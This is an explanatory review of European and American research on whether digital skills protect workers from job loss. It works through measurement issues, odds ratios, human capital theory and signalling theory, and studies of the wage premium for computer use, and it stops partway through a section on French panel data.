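# Do digital skills protect workers from job loss? European evidence and the signalling interpretation

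## The question and the terms it uses

Digital skills are the ability to use computers, software and online services, from sending an email to writing code. In the European Union, they seem to help people get work more than keep it. *The impact of a decade of digital transformation on employment* (Richiardi, Westhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that people with more digital skills in 2010 were more likely to have a job in 2019, but found no clear link among those who already had a job in 2010.

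Several explanations fit this pattern. Digital skills may make workers more useful, so that employers hire them, keep them and pay them for it (the productive-skill reading). Or the skills may matter mostly at hiring, because employers treat them, or a certificate for them, as a sign of qualities they cannot observe in an applicant. On this signalling reading, an employer who has watched somebody work for five years no longer needs the sign. The link may also come from selection, if the workers who got computers and training were already doing well. Richiardi and colleagues favour learning at work: people in jobs pick up new digital skills as their tasks change, so the skills they started with matter little. They call this the "conveyor belt" hypothesis and say it needs more testing. The explanations have different implications for governments that pay for digital training, and the evidence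 for each depends heavily on how researchers measure skills and define keeping a job.

### Digitalisation in Europe from the 1980s to the 2010s

The microprocessor dates from the early 1970s and at first went into fairly niche products such as video games and personal computers. *Work in the Digital Era* (Fernández-Macías, González Vázquez and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that microprocessors took two or three decades to spread through the whole economy. During the 1980s and 1990s office staff moved their typing, bookkeeping and filing onto personal computers, while manufacturers, especially carmakers, installed industrial robots. Policymakers linked digital skills to employability as early as 1993, in a European Commission White Paper, according to the foreword to *Setting Europe on course for a human digital transition* (2022),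 a report by Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training. In 1995 about 40% of workers in the fifteen countries that then made up the EU used a computer at work, and by 2015 about 60% did, according to *The effect of computer use on job quality* (Menon, Salvatori and Zwysen, 2018). The internet connected these machines, and in the 2010s firms began to rent software and storage online instead of running their own servers. Eurostat figures published by EUbusiness show that 17.8% of EU enterprises paid for such cloud services in 2014 and 52.7% in 2025. Businesses mostly adopted artificial intelligence later. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the share using it at 13% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

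Fernández-Macías and colleagues distinguish three processes. Automation replaces labour with machines, digitisation brings more digital tools into existing work, and platformisation hands the coordination of work to digital platforms. A welding robot can end a welder's job even if the welder has good digital skills, whereas new accounting software mostly changes what a clerk has to know. The same researchers conclude that automation had a modest and often positive effect on the number of jobs in Europe, and that digital technology had a much larger effect on how work is coordinated and controlled. If they are right, technology destroyed fewer jobs in this period than many people feared, so digital skills had less job loss to protect workers from. Individual workers can still lose out when total employment does not fall, since a new job in a software company may not go to the person who lost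 one in a warehouse.

### Measuring digital skills

The official EU definition is broad, covering the "confident, critical and responsible use" of digital technologies for learning, work and taking part in society. The DigComp framework divides it into 21 competences, including programming, online manners and awareness of the environmental impact of technology. Labour economists use a narrower definition, usually limited to whatever a survey measured. They have three main sources of data.

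The best-known test of digital skills is part of the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). The survey's first round, in the 2010s, included a module on "problem solving in technology-rich environments", which OECD analysts describe as a way to capture how well people process information in digital settings. A great advantage of a test is that respondents have to do the task. But the module ran only on a computer. People who could not use one took the literacy and numeracy tests on paper and, as a European Commission paper on the survey notes, did not take the problem-solving test. The adults with the weakest digital skills, whom training programmes most want to reach, therefore have no score.

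The 2023 round does not fill the gap, because the OECD replaced the module with a test of "adaptive problem solving", in which people choose among physical, social and digital resources. The OECD explains in *Adult problem solving skills* that the change avoids confusing problem solving with computer skills and lets more adults take part. However, the new score no longer isolates digital skills. The tests also measure skills at only one point in time. If a woman with an office job scored high in 2012, we cannot tell from her score whether the skill got her the job or she learned it there.

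**Reported activities.** Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys households every year about their use of computers and the internet. Respondents are not tested. They report which activities they have carried out, and statisticians assume that a person who has done something has the skill to do it. *Measuring Digital Skills across the EU* (Vuorikari, Jerzak and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version of the resulting Digital Skills Indicator, which uses 30 activities in five areas: information, communication, content creation, safety and problem solving. One activity in each area is enough for "at least basic" skills. Someone who looked up the price of a washing machine, sent an email, edited a photo, refused an app access to their location and checked a bank balance online would qualify. According to Eurostat, 93% of people in the EU used the internet at least once a week in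 2025, but only 60% had at least basic skills. The EU wants 80% to have them by 2030.

The activities differ greatly in difficulty. In the data that Vuorikari and colleagues analysed, 82% of respondents had sent or received email and only 6% had written code. Richiardi and colleagues built their own index from 22 activities in an earlier version of the survey and accounted for differences in difficulty using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. For each activity, the method estimates the skill level at which half of people would have done it and how sharply the activity separates more skilled people from less skilled ones. A person's score then reflects which activities they reported as well as how many.

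Three weaknesses matter for research on employment. First, people may overstate what they have done, or may have done it only once, with help. Second, the internet questions concern private use, and the list has no item for the software of a particular trade, so a planner who spends all day in a stock-control system gets no credit for it. Third, since the revision, looking for a job or sending an application online has counted as one of the problem-solving activities. A jobless person who applies for work online therefore scores higher partly because of being jobless, which distorts any comparison between digital skills and employment. This item is also the one most weakly related to the total score. Richiardi and colleagues did not include it among their 22 activities, so this problem does not affect their result. Cedefop also warns that the method introduced in 2021 starts a new series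 that cannot be compared with earlier years.

**Computer use at work.** The oldest approach is to ask workers whether they use a computer in their job. The European Working Conditions Survey has included this question since the 1990s, and Menon and colleagues drew their figures of 40% and 60% from it. Until 2010 the question mentioned "PCs, network, mainframe"; in 2015 the wording changed to include laptops and smartphones. Menon and colleagues found no suspicious jump between the two years, but they caution that such questions may capture digital technology less well in low-skilled manual work. For example, a warehouse picker who follows instructions from a headset might reasonably answer "never".

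Computer use at work describes a job at least as much as a person. Employers decide who gets a computer, so users may be a selected group, and a skilled programmer who drives a taxi counts as a non-user. People without a job have no computer use at work to report, so this measure cannot show whether digital skills help anyone find a job. Indicators that rate whole occupations by how digital they are have the same limitations. The comparison in the European Commission's *Digital skills in Europe* (2025) shows that these ratings agree reasonably well, but two accountants get the same rating even if one has much weaker digital skills.

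Richiardi and colleagues needed the employment data in EU-SILC, the EU's main longitudinal survey of incomes and living conditions, but it contains no measure of digital skill, so they imputed one. They used the Eurostat activities survey to estimate how digital skill varies with gender, age, education, occupation and employment status in each country and year, then gave each person in EU-SILC the score those traits predicted. Two women of the same age, education, occupation and employment status in the same country and year get the same score, even if one builds websites in the evening and the other avoids computers.

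### Losing a job, being out of work, finding a job, and pay

The claim that digital skills "protect" workers can refer to several outcomes. Job loss is the ending of a job against the worker's will, through a layoff, a dismissal or the closure of a workplace. This is different from being without a job some years later, because people also resign, retire, fall ill or leave to look after a parent, and many who lose a job have another by the time a researcher checks. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they want work and are looking for it. Richiardi and colleagues compare people who have a job with everyone who does not, including early retirees and students.

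Job finding is the move from being out of work into a job. Skills could plausibly affect it without affecting job loss, because different people make the two decisions using different information. A recruiter judges applicants from their applications, while a manager deciding on a dismissal already knows the worker, and a board closing a plant doesn't look at individuals.

Pay can rise or fall while a person stays in the same job, and researchers' measures of it are not interchangeable. The OECD reports that adults who score one standard deviation higher on adaptive problem solving earn about 7% more per hour and are 4 percentage points more likely to participate in the labour market. Participation includes people who are looking for a job, so the second figure is not an employment rate. Richiardi and colleagues measure earnings by household income, so a worker whose partner gets a raise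 would appear better off in their data.

An invented example shows the differences. In 2010 Marta enters invoices for a furniture maker. In May 2012 the company buys software that reads invoices automatically and lays her off. After fourteen months out of work, she joins a haulage firm at a lower wage, and she still works there in 2019. A researcher with monthly payroll records would see a job loss, a spell out of work, a job finding and a pay cut. A researcher who knows only whether Marta had a job in 2010 and in 2019 would record her as employed both times, the same as a colleague who was never laid off. Her colleague Jan keeps his job until 2018, when he happily retires at 62. The second researcher would record him as not employed in 2019, so his outcome would look worse than Marta's.

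Like this second researcher, Richiardi and colleagues know whether people had a job at the start and end of a period. They say they cannot check whether someone changed job or industry in between. Their finding for people already in work concerns having a job later, which is related to, but not the same as, avoiding job loss.

### Reading an odds ratio

Much of the evidence on employment comes as odds ratios, because the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, such as having a job, produces them. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 50% chance of having a job means odds of 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

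A person with a 50% chance of being in work has odds of 1. An advantage with an odds ratio of 1.44 raises those odds by 44%, to 1.44. Probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the chance of being in work rises to 1.44 / 2.44, or about 59%, a gain of nine percentage points. The example is close to Richiardi and colleagues' estimate for less educated people of working age, where the advantage is one standard deviation more digital skill. If skills follow a bell curve, that is the distance between the person in the middle and someone who outscores about 84% of the population.

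The same odds ratio produces smaller gains for people whose chances were already good:

| Chance of a job before | Odds before | Odds after (× 1.44) | Chance of a job after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 26% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.44 | 59% |
| 80% | 4 | 5.76 | 85% |
| 90% | 9 | 12.96 | 93% |

Odds ratios can also make real protection against layoffs very hard to detect. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 workers all have jobs in 2010. Employers lay off 100 of the workers with weak digital skills and 50 of those with strong skills. By 2019, nine in ten of the laid-off workers have found new jobs, and another 150 people in each group have stopped working for reasons such as retirement or illness. That leaves 840 of the first group and 845 of the second with a job in 2019. The odds of having a job are 5.25 and 5.45, so the odds ratio is 1.04. Few surveys could distinguish that from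 1, even though digital skills halved the risk of being laid off.

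## Theory: four reasons digital skills and employment could go together

Better records of layoffs would show whether workers with digital skills lose their jobs less often, but not why. Economists have studied related questions since the 1960s, usually about schooling, and their theories provide the strongest version of each of the four explanations. One result is that a skill can make workers more productive and better paid without reducing their risk of being laid off.

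### Skills that make workers more useful

Human capital theory treats what people can do as an asset that they or their employers invest in. Becker (1994), in *Investment in Human Capital*, which dates from 1962, divided on-the-job training into general and specific. General training, such as a spreadsheet course, makes a worker more productive in many firms. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than in others. Knowing one furniture maker's own stock system, for example, is worth little elsewhere.

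Once a clerk can use spreadsheets, other firms would pay her more, so her employer has to match them or lose her. In a competitive labour market her pay rises by as much as her output, and the employer earns nothing on the training. Becker concluded that trainees pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower pay while they learn. His exception was the American armed forces, which paid for training that civilian employers also valued but did not match civilian pay afterwards, and the people with the most marketable skills tended to leave.

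Other firms won't pay for a purely specific skill, so an employer could pay for the training and keep the whole return. But a worker who gains nothing from staying may quit, and then the firm loses its investment. Becker therefore expected the firm and the worker to share the costs and returns. The worker then earns more than other firms would offer but less than he produces.

Workers whose skills are specific to one firm are paid less than they produce, and that gap protects them from layoffs. In an invented example, Ewa and Tomas each produce €40,000 a year for the same firm. Ewa's skills are general, so any firm would pay her €40,000, and her own firm does. Tomas's skills are specific to the firm's own systems, so he would earn €30,000 elsewhere, and the firm pays him €34,000. Then orders fall, and the value of what each produces drops to €36,000. The firm now loses €4,000 a year on Ewa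 but still makes €2,000 on Tomas, so it lays off Ewa. If only this firm is in trouble, she soon finds another job, because other firms still value her skills at €40,000. Most digital skills that governments teach are general, like Ewa's, so under Becker's theory they should help people find work and raise their pay, but do little to prevent layoffs.

The conclusion depends on pay following output closely. Where a collective agreement sets one rate for a whole grade, a clerk with better digital skills produces more for the same money, so her employer has a reason to keep her. Workers with more general skills may also have more specific skills. In *Job Training, Wage Growth, and Labor Turnover*, Jacob Mincer used survey data on American men from 1968 to 1983 and found that those who received training changed employers less and that their pay grew 4–6% faster per year while they were training.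 He explained both results by arguing that workers who get more of one kind of training tend to get more of the other. Turnover includes resignations, so his result is not direct evidence about layoffs.

Becker did not ask which work machines take over. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, did, by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. A task is routine in their sense if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, like adding up a column of figures. Computers replace workers in routine tasks and make workers more productive in nonroutine ones, such as solving unfamiliar problems or persuading a client. In their formal model, a firm's output is

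Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where R is routine labour, C is computing power, N is nonroutine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because R and C simply add up, a firm will never pay more for a unit of routine work than for the computing power that does the same. When computing gets cheaper, routine pay falls with it. Firms also buy more computing, which raises the value of each hour of nonroutine work.

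People then choose the task that pays them best. Suppose a bookkeeper can do 10 units of routine bookkeeping or 6 units of advising clients. If bookkeeping pays 4 per unit and advice pays 5, she keeps books and earns 40. Cheaper software lowers the pay for bookkeeping to 2 and raises the pay for advice to 6. She switches to advice and earns 36, less than before. A colleague who is equally good at bookkeeping can do 7 units of advice because he handles the analysis software well. He would also have kept books before the change, but now he earns 42 from advice, more than before.

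Digital skill helps a worker when he uses it in work that the computer does not do. Typing invoices quickly into a ledger is a digital skill, but it gives no protection against software that reads invoices. The line between routine and nonroutine work shifts over time. Autor and colleagues classed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting as nonroutine, and machines now do both. Their model also lets workers move freely between tasks and has no unemployment, so it describes which work disappears better than what happens to the people who did it.

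### Certificates as signals

The explanations so far assume that employers know what each worker can do. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, assumed that they don't know this when hiring, and compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer estimates an applicant's productivity from observable personal characteristics. Spence called the characteristics that applicants can't control, such as age, "indices", and the ones they can change, such as education, "signals".

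A signal separates good applicants from weaker ones only if it costs the good ones less, counting time and effort as well as fees. Bonoli and Liechti, in *Job market signalling, labour market disadvantage and activation*, a review of how signalling affects jobless people, put the condition more loosely and say that a signal must be costly to acquire. That is not enough, because a certificate that costs everyone the same is worth getting either for all applicants or for none.

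Suppose half of all applicants are able and produce 40, the other half produce 30, and employers cannot tell them apart in an interview, so they pay everyone the average of 35. Then a digital certificate that teaches nothing becomes available. Studying for it costs able applicants 4 and the others 12, because the others need more evenings and more attempts. (For simplicity, pay and costs all fall in one year.) If employers come to believe that certificate holders produce 40 and everyone else 30, and pay accordingly, an able applicant is left with 40 − 4 = 36 with the certificate and 30 without it, so she takes it. One of the others would be left with 40 − 12 = 28, which is less than 30, so he doesn't.

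Employers now find that every certificate holder they hire does produce 40, as they expected. Spence called this an equilibrium. Employers' beliefs shape their pay offers, applicants decide whether to get the certificate based on those offers, and the resulting hires give employers no reason to change their beliefs. To an outsider, the certificate appears to make people more productive, because its holders earn more and do better work, even though they learned nothing by getting it.

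Suppose next that a government pays the fees and the provider makes the course easy, so that the costs fall to 1 and 4. If employers went on paying certificate holders 40, the weaker applicants would keep 36 by enrolling, instead of the 30 they would earn without a certificate, so they would all enrol. Certificate holders would then produce 35 on average, and employers would cut their pay to 35. If employers assume that anyone without a certificate produces only 30, both groups are still better off taking the course, even at the lower pay. The certificate then becomes a requirement from which employers learn nothing about applicants. Spence showed that such requirements can persist.

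| | No certificate | Hard certificate (costs 4 and 12) | Easy certificate (costs 1 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes it | – | The able | Everyone |
| Pay of the able | 35 | 40 | 35 |
| Pay of the others | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Left after costs, the able | 35 | 36 | 34 |
| Left after costs, the others | 35 | 30 | 31 |
| Average output | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Average left after costs | 35 | 33 | 32.5 |

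Average output is the same in all three cases. The hard certificate moves income from the others to the able and adds study costs that average 2 per worker. It can leave even the able worse off. If 80% of applicants were able, everyone would earn 38 if no certificate existed, while the able would keep only 36 after study costs if one did. Each of them would still take it, because a worker without it would then earn 30.

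Spence accepted one objection to this bleak picture, that sorting can be useful in itself. If able workers are worth more in some jobs than in others, a certificate that directs them there raises output. But he replied that making the requirement harder than necessary does not improve the sorting. In the example, any certificate that costs the able less than 10 and the others more than 10 sorts applicants perfectly, and the cheapest such certificate wastes the least.

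The result also changes if the course teaches something. Suppose the easy course raises everyone's output by 5, to 45 and 35. Everyone takes it, pay settles at 40, and the able are left with 39 and the others with 36. Employers still cannot tell the two groups apart, so the certificate has no value as a signal, but both groups are better off than they would be without it. Spence also noted that if education is very productive relative to its cost, everyone invests in it and it may stop working as a signal.

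Signals can also harm the people who send them. Bonoli and Liechti describe a 1980s experiment in Dayton, Ohio, that gave a randomly chosen group of disadvantaged jobseekers vouchers to show employers. Anyone who hired a voucher holder would get back half of the wages for a year. After eight weeks, jobseekers without vouchers were far more likely to have found work. The most likely explanation is that employers took the generous subsidy as a sign of a poor applicant. A certificate from a course that only the long-term unemployed attend could have the same effect, whatever they learned.

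### Certificates for skill and certificates for diligence

The certificate in the example indicated general ability, whereas many digital credentials are meant to indicate a particular skill. The two are easy to confuse because a sensible employer would reward both. Suppose one certificate is awarded for completing forty hours of online lessons and another for building a working stock spreadsheet under exam conditions. The first shows an employer that the applicant finishes what she starts, and the second shows that she can build the spreadsheet. If a government pays for courses until everyone can pass the exam, more people will be able to build spreadsheets. If it instead helps everyone complete the forty hours, nobody becomes more diligent, and employers lose a way of identifying diligent people.

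Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2024), in *Do Microcredentials Help New Workers Enter the Market?*, studied exam-based credentials on an online freelancing platform, which offers more than 300 computer-marked tests in subjects such as programming languages and office software. The questions are narrow (one is about the correct way to use a custom tag in a Java web page), so the researchers think that results depend more on specific knowledge than on general ability. Freelancers earned 8.9% more in the two weeks after gaining an additional credential. The increase came mainly from better-paid projects and very little from winning more projects. Two weeks is too short for most people to become much more productive, so Kässi and Lehdonvirta attribute the increase to lower uncertainty among employers.

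It is harder to say what clients become less uncertain about, though. The paper's theoretical model defines ability as anything lasting that helps a person both pass tests and do well in the work, including diligence and taking freelancing seriously. A client may value the Java certificate because the job needs Java, or because someone who makes the effort to sit the test is probably also reliable about things like answering emails. Teaching everyone on the platform Java would have different effects under these two explanations.

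### What employers learn after hiring

Kässi and Lehdonvirta's model also shows why a credential should matter less as an employer gets to know somebody. In simplified form, the employer pays

pay = λ × (productivity as the employer observes it) + (1 − λ) × (productivity that the credential implies)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the accuracy of the employer's own observation. Suppose a certificate suggests that a new web designer produces 40, but his work so far looks more like 32. An employer who has seen one small project might put λ at 0.25 and pay 38. After several years λ might be 0.9, and the same evidence would lead to pay of 32.8.

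The best-known test of this idea is Altonji and Pierret (2001), *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, which followed 2,976 young American men whose scores on a military aptitude test were available to the researchers but, they assumed, not to employers. When the men started work, an extra year of schooling was associated with about 8.3% higher pay, and a higher test score with almost no difference. Ten years later, an extra year of schooling was associated with only about 6% higher pay, and a test score one standard deviation higher with about 7%. Employers seem to have judged new workers by their schooling at first and gradually learned who was good at the job. The evidence for the test score's growing effect is statistically strong, but the decline for schooling is less certain, with a standard error about half the size of the estimate.

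The return to schooling also fell with experience only when Altonji and Pierret let the value of the test score change with experience. Otherwise it hardly moved. If employers' first guesses are right on average, years of observation will on average confirm them. In the example above, certificate holders earn 40 at the start and still earn 40 after five years, because they produce 40. Only people whom the certificate misrepresents see their pay change. A lasting pay gap between people with and without a digital credential is therefore compatible with pure signalling. To detect signalling in pay records, researchers need a measure of productivity that employers could not see at the start.

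Employer learning also limits how much signalling can explain. Altonji and Pierret (1996), in *Employer Learning and the Signaling Value of Education*, concluded that even if employers learn relatively slowly, signalling of ability can account for only a limited part of the return to education. If an employer discovers an able worker's ability within two years, a certificate that signals it raises her pay for two years instead of her whole career. This argument is weaker for people without a job, because an employer learns about a worker only after hiring her.

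### Who gets the computer

Employers use what they learn about their staff to decide, for instance, whom to send on a course or who should get new software first. If managers give computers to workers they already trust, those workers will earn more and stay longer than their colleagues even if the computer contributes nothing. This is the strongest form of the selection reading, and the earlier theories support it. Becker wrote that his theory could explain why more able people receive more training.

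Altonji and Pierret found some evidence of this behaviour in their data on company training. If training builds general skills and workers pay for it, pay growth should dip in the year of the training and pick up afterwards. Instead, pay grew about 2.5% more in the year of the training, with no further gain the year after. This is consistent with employers discovering that a worker is good, raising her pay and sending her on a course, all at about the same time. Other estimates in the paper, based on pay levels, fit the ordinary human capital explanation better, with lower pay during training and higher pay as training accumulates. They concluded that both processes were at work, but that their training data, which before 1988 left out courses of less than four weeks, were too poor to show how much each contributed.

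Selection can also happen without a manager's involvement. People who learned to use the internet early may have been healthier or better connected than others of the same age and education. Because Richiardi and colleagues imputed digital skill, selection in their study would come mainly from differences between groups rather than between individuals of the same age and education.

### Learning at work

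If managers train only their best people, everyone else's skills should fall behind. Under the conveyor-belt hypothesis, by contrast, everyone in a job keeps up, and digital skills make it easier for people outside work to get a job.

In its strongest form, this reading implies that colleagues' skills converge. Suppose two payroll clerks start in 2010, one comfortable with computers and the other not. In 2013 their employer replaces the paper forms with an online system, and both spend a month learning it. By 2019 their initial difference in skill no longer matters. A third clerk, who lost her job in 2011, has never used such a system, and her skills are out of date. Richiardi and colleagues suspect that advanced, specialised skills become outdated fastest, which would explain why digital skills seemed to help highly educated people less.

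Autor and colleagues offer indirect support from American data for 1960 to 1998. They estimated how much the shift towards nonroutine tasks raised demand for college graduates, and attributed almost half of the effect to changes in tasks within occupations. Secretaries' work, for example, changed a great deal while their job title stayed the same. Data on occupations cannot show whether the same secretaries learned the new tasks or younger ones replaced them.

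Becker's theory, however, implies that employers in a competitive market have no reason to pay for training in general skills, so they will provide it only if workers accept lower pay while they learn. They have more reason to pay if the new system is partly specific to the firm, or if the firm cannot use software it has already bought until its staff understand it.

### What each reading predicts

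The table presents each explanation separately, though several may hold at once. The last two columns describe experiments that randomly choose which jobseekers get a certificate or a course.

| Reading | Finding a job | Keeping a job | Pay after some years | Certificate without training | Training without a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive skill | Digital skills help | They help if the worker produces more than she earns; otherwise little effect | Higher while the skill is scarce and useful | Helps only people who already have the skill, by making it visible | Helps, once employers can see the skill in an interview or on the job |
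| Signalling | Credentials help | Little effect once the employer knows the worker | Average gap can last; it fades between equally productive workers | Helps, until employers notice that holders are no better than others | No effect |
| Selection | Skilled people do better, but not because of the skill | Skilled people do better, but not because of the skill | Higher, and already higher before the computer or course | No effect | No effect |
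| Learning at work | Digital skills help | Starting skills matter little | Early gap narrows as colleagues catch up | Little effect, unless it gets the person hired | Helps jobless people; little effect for those in work |

Several of these explanations could account for digital skills helping people find a job but not keep one. Signalling fits because employers rely on the credential when hiring but can observe the work afterwards. Even if credentials mark abler people, employers need not keep them longer. If pay follows output, a worker who produces 30 and earns 30 is as much worth keeping as one who produces 40 and earns 40. Also, people hired without a credential must have convinced the employer in some other way, perhaps with a good reference, so workers with and without credentials differ less inside the firm than outside it.

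The pattern also fits learning at work, but there the reason is that the skills themselves converge. It can fit the productive-skill reading too. If nearly every office job requires email and spreadsheets, employers hire only people who can use them, and the remaining differences among employees are too small to affect who stays. Becker's argument about general skills implies the same pattern without any convergence. Selection by managers fits worst, because managers who give computers to the people they value should also keep them.

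Researchers can distinguish productive skill from signalling by teaching some jobseekers without certifying them, or by showing employers a certificate for only some of the people who have the skill. They can distinguish signalling from selection by sending employers fictitious applications that are identical except that one lists a certificate. If the replies differ because of the certificate, employers are using it. Under the selection explanation, the certificate by itself should make no difference. The replies measure employers' interest in an applicant, not whether they would hire that person.

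Timing helps separate productive skill from selection. If workers who get a computer in 2015 already earned more than their colleagues in 2012, the computer did not cause that earlier gap. This comparison still misses selection when a manager notices a worker's talent and gives them a computer in the same month, so random assignment is stronger evidence.

Learning at work is harder to isolate, because testing it requires measuring the same employees' skills repeatedly. If employees learn digital skills on the job, those who start with weak skills should catch up after new software arrives. If these skills make workers more productive, those who don't catch up should lose their jobs more often, or at least earn less. If selection explains the link, training should go mostly to people who were already ahead, whereas if learning at work explains it, training should reach the rest of the staff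 too.

Signalling and learning at work make the same prediction for most European workers in the 2010s, but they are easier to tell apart in firms where technology did not change. Employers in these firms still get to know their staff, so under signalling the credentials people arrived with should gradually stop mattering. If learning at work is the explanation, differences in digital skill should remain, because nobody has a new system to learn. Identifying these firms requires data on both employers and workers, and Richiardi and colleagues recommend testing their hypothesis with administrative records that link the two.

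## Wage and employment records of computer users

By the late 1990s, French economists had linked workers' survey answers to data on their employers and used the linked data to test whether computers raised pay and protected jobs. The debate about pay had started in the United States.

### The premium for using a computer

In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, Krueger (1991; journal version 1993) asked whether American employees earned more because they used a computer at work. His main source was the Current Population Survey, a large household survey that included questions about computers in October 1984 and October 1989. Between those dates, the share of workers using a computer at work rose from about 25% to 37%. Users earned 32% more per hour than non-users in 1984 and 38% more in 1989.

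Much of that gap came from other differences between users and non-users. Among workers similar in education, experience, sex, union membership and other characteristics, the premium was 18.5% in 1984 and 20.6% in 1989. Comparing workers within 44 occupations lowered the 1989 figure to about 14%, and also accounting for industry lowered it to about 11%. Overall, Krueger put the premium at 10–15%.

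Krueger checked whether employers might simply give computers to abler people, who would have earned more anyway. People who used a computer only at home earned about 7% more than those who used none, while people who used one only at work earned about 18% more. Among secretaries, the largest narrowly defined occupation in the survey, computer users earned 6% more than non-users in 1984 and 9% more in 1989. In a separate sample of young workers who had finished high school and gone no further, the premium was about 11% and hardly changed when he took school grades and test scores into account. Comparing people born in different years gave a premium of about 29%, but the estimate was imprecise and the method failed a test of its assumptions.

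None of this rules out selection. A manager who gives the first computer to the most dependable clerk is choosing on a trait that school grades and the clerk's activities at home may not capture. Krueger's results hint at such choices, since the best-paid use of a computer in 1989 was email, probably because senior executives were using it. He argued that if the best workers got computers first, the premium should have fallen as more ordinary workers got them, but it rose slightly. However, the pay gap between more and less educated Americans was widening in those years. If employers were paying more for ability in general, a premium that reflected ability could have held up too.

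Krueger's most direct evidence that employers valued the skill itself came from a phone survey of temporary employment agencies in four cities, of which 83 responded. Of these, 84% gave applicants a written or practical test of computer skills. They reported that secretaries typically earned $12.77 an hour with such skills and $9.14 without. Most agencies (62%) trained people before placing them, and nearly always paid for the training. That is surprising under Becker's theory, because the skills were general and a temp who has not started work cannot accept lower pay in return. Krueger took this as a sign that the skills were very valuable, and suggested that public training programmes could profitably concentrate on them. The tests also weaken the signalling interpretation, at least for secretaries in 1991, because an agency that tests applicants' skills directly has little use for a certificate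 of those skills.

### Pencils

DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The returns to computer use revisited*, repeated the comparison with three large German surveys, from 1979, 1985–86 and 1991–92. The German premium for computer use was very similar to the American one. But people who used calculators, telephones or pencils at work, or who worked sitting down, also earned more.

Nearly everyone can use a pencil, so no employer pays extra for it. Pencil users had office jobs, and probably also had traits that help people get such jobs and do well in them, many of which surveys don't record. If the higher pay of pencil users reflects those traits, the same may be true of computer users. DiNardo and Pischke showed that Krueger's kind of comparison could produce a premium whether or not the tool affected pay, but they did not prove that computers added nothing to pay.

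Ten years later, *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007), a discussion paper from the German research institute ZEW, added the 1998–99 round of the same survey. The table shows how much more users of each tool earned than otherwise similar workers who did not use it. The calculation includes all the tools at once, so the figure for computers does not also capture pay differences linked to telephone use. The first three columns come from DiNardo and Pischke and the last from Spitz-Oener.

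| Tool | 1979 | 1985–86 | 1991–92 | 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 6.8% | 11.1% | 13.4% | 15.7% |
| Calculator | 1.7% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Telephone | 7.5% | 4.4% | 4.6% | −1.9% |
| Pen or pencil | 6.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Working while sitting | 6.0% | 5.1% | – | 6.7% |

In 1979, the wage premium for using a pencil at work was almost as large as the premium for using a computer. By 1998–99 the pencil premium had disappeared and the computer premium had more than doubled. Spitz-Oener found that computer users in 1998–99 earned about 31% more than non-users before any adjustment. The gap was 20% among people with similar education, experience and family circumstances, 13% among those who also did similar tasks at work, and still about 8% within 78 occupational groups. The pencil premium was statistically indistinguishable from zero once she took tasks into account.

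Her explanation, which she calls speculative, is that computer users and pencil users had come to do different work. In 1979 both groups were largely office workers, technicians and sales clerks. Twenty years later this was still true of computer users, but pencil users included more mechanics, electricians, masons and nurses. Occupations that adopted computers faster had also moved further towards analysing, advising and negotiating, which pay better.

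This is good evidence that computers changed what office workers did, and it fits the task model of Autor, Levy and Murnane. It is weaker evidence against the original objection that the computer premium reflects selection. Even if both premiums had always reflected selection, the pencil premium would vanish and the computer premium would survive if computers still identified office workers and pencils no longer did. Spitz-Oener herself found some selection. She estimated that computer users gained about 15% from using one but that the average worker would gain only about 13%, so people without computers in 1998–99 would have gained less than users did.

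Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997), in *Computing Inequality*, attributed 30–50% of the faster growth in demand for skilled workers since 1970 to the spread of computers. Computers could have this effect even if the people using them earned no premium, for example if an engineer becomes more valuable because an assistant produces the drawings on a computer. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a later paper from the Levy Economics Institute, used American data that earlier researchers had not examined and concluded that measured returns to computer use were too high.

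### Following the same people in France

Germany's surveys interviewed different people each time, so nobody could check what computer users had earned before. *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection* (Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz, 1999) used French panel data, which follow the same people over time, matched with data on their firms. Computer users earned 15–20% more than non-users, a gap similar to that in the United States, but they had already been earning more before the new technology arrived. The total return to using a computer was about 2%. The 1997 version of the paper allowed for errors in reported computer use and still put the return at no more than 4%.

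Suppose two clerks, Claire and Denis, earn €11.50 and €10 an hour. Claire then gets a computer and Denis does not. A few years later, she earns €11.96 and he earns €10.20. A researcher who sees only the later year finds that the computer user earns 17% more. A researcher with both years sees that Claire's pay rose by 4% and Denis's by 2%, and credits the computer with only the difference of two percentage points, because the rest of the gap existed before she had it.

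In a simple version of the method, the logarithm of a person's pay is

ln(pay) = a + b × C + other factors

where a stands for everything lasting about the person that affects pay, C is 1 if the person uses a computer and 0 otherwise, and b is the return to using one. Subtracting the first year from the second removes a, because it is the same in both. What remains is the change in pay among people who started or stopped using a computer, compared with everyone else.

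The data on firms address a different kind of selection, since a firm that pays everyone well may also buy computers early. Gollac and Kramarz, in *Utilisation de l'informatique, salaire et risque de chômage*, a report for the French planning commission, cite American and British studies which found that firms using new technology already paid more before they installed it.

Comparing changes in each worker's wages over time removes only the effects of traits that stay constant, so it still misses selection if a manager noticed a worker's talent in the year she got a computer. Other errors make the return to computer use look too small. Spitz-Oener notes that employers rarely cut pay, so workers who stop using a computer usually keep the higher wage, and the computer appears to have little effect on pay. Also, if employers start paying more for ability, the wages of able workers rise whether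 or not they use a computer, and comparing wage changes no longer removes the effect of ability.

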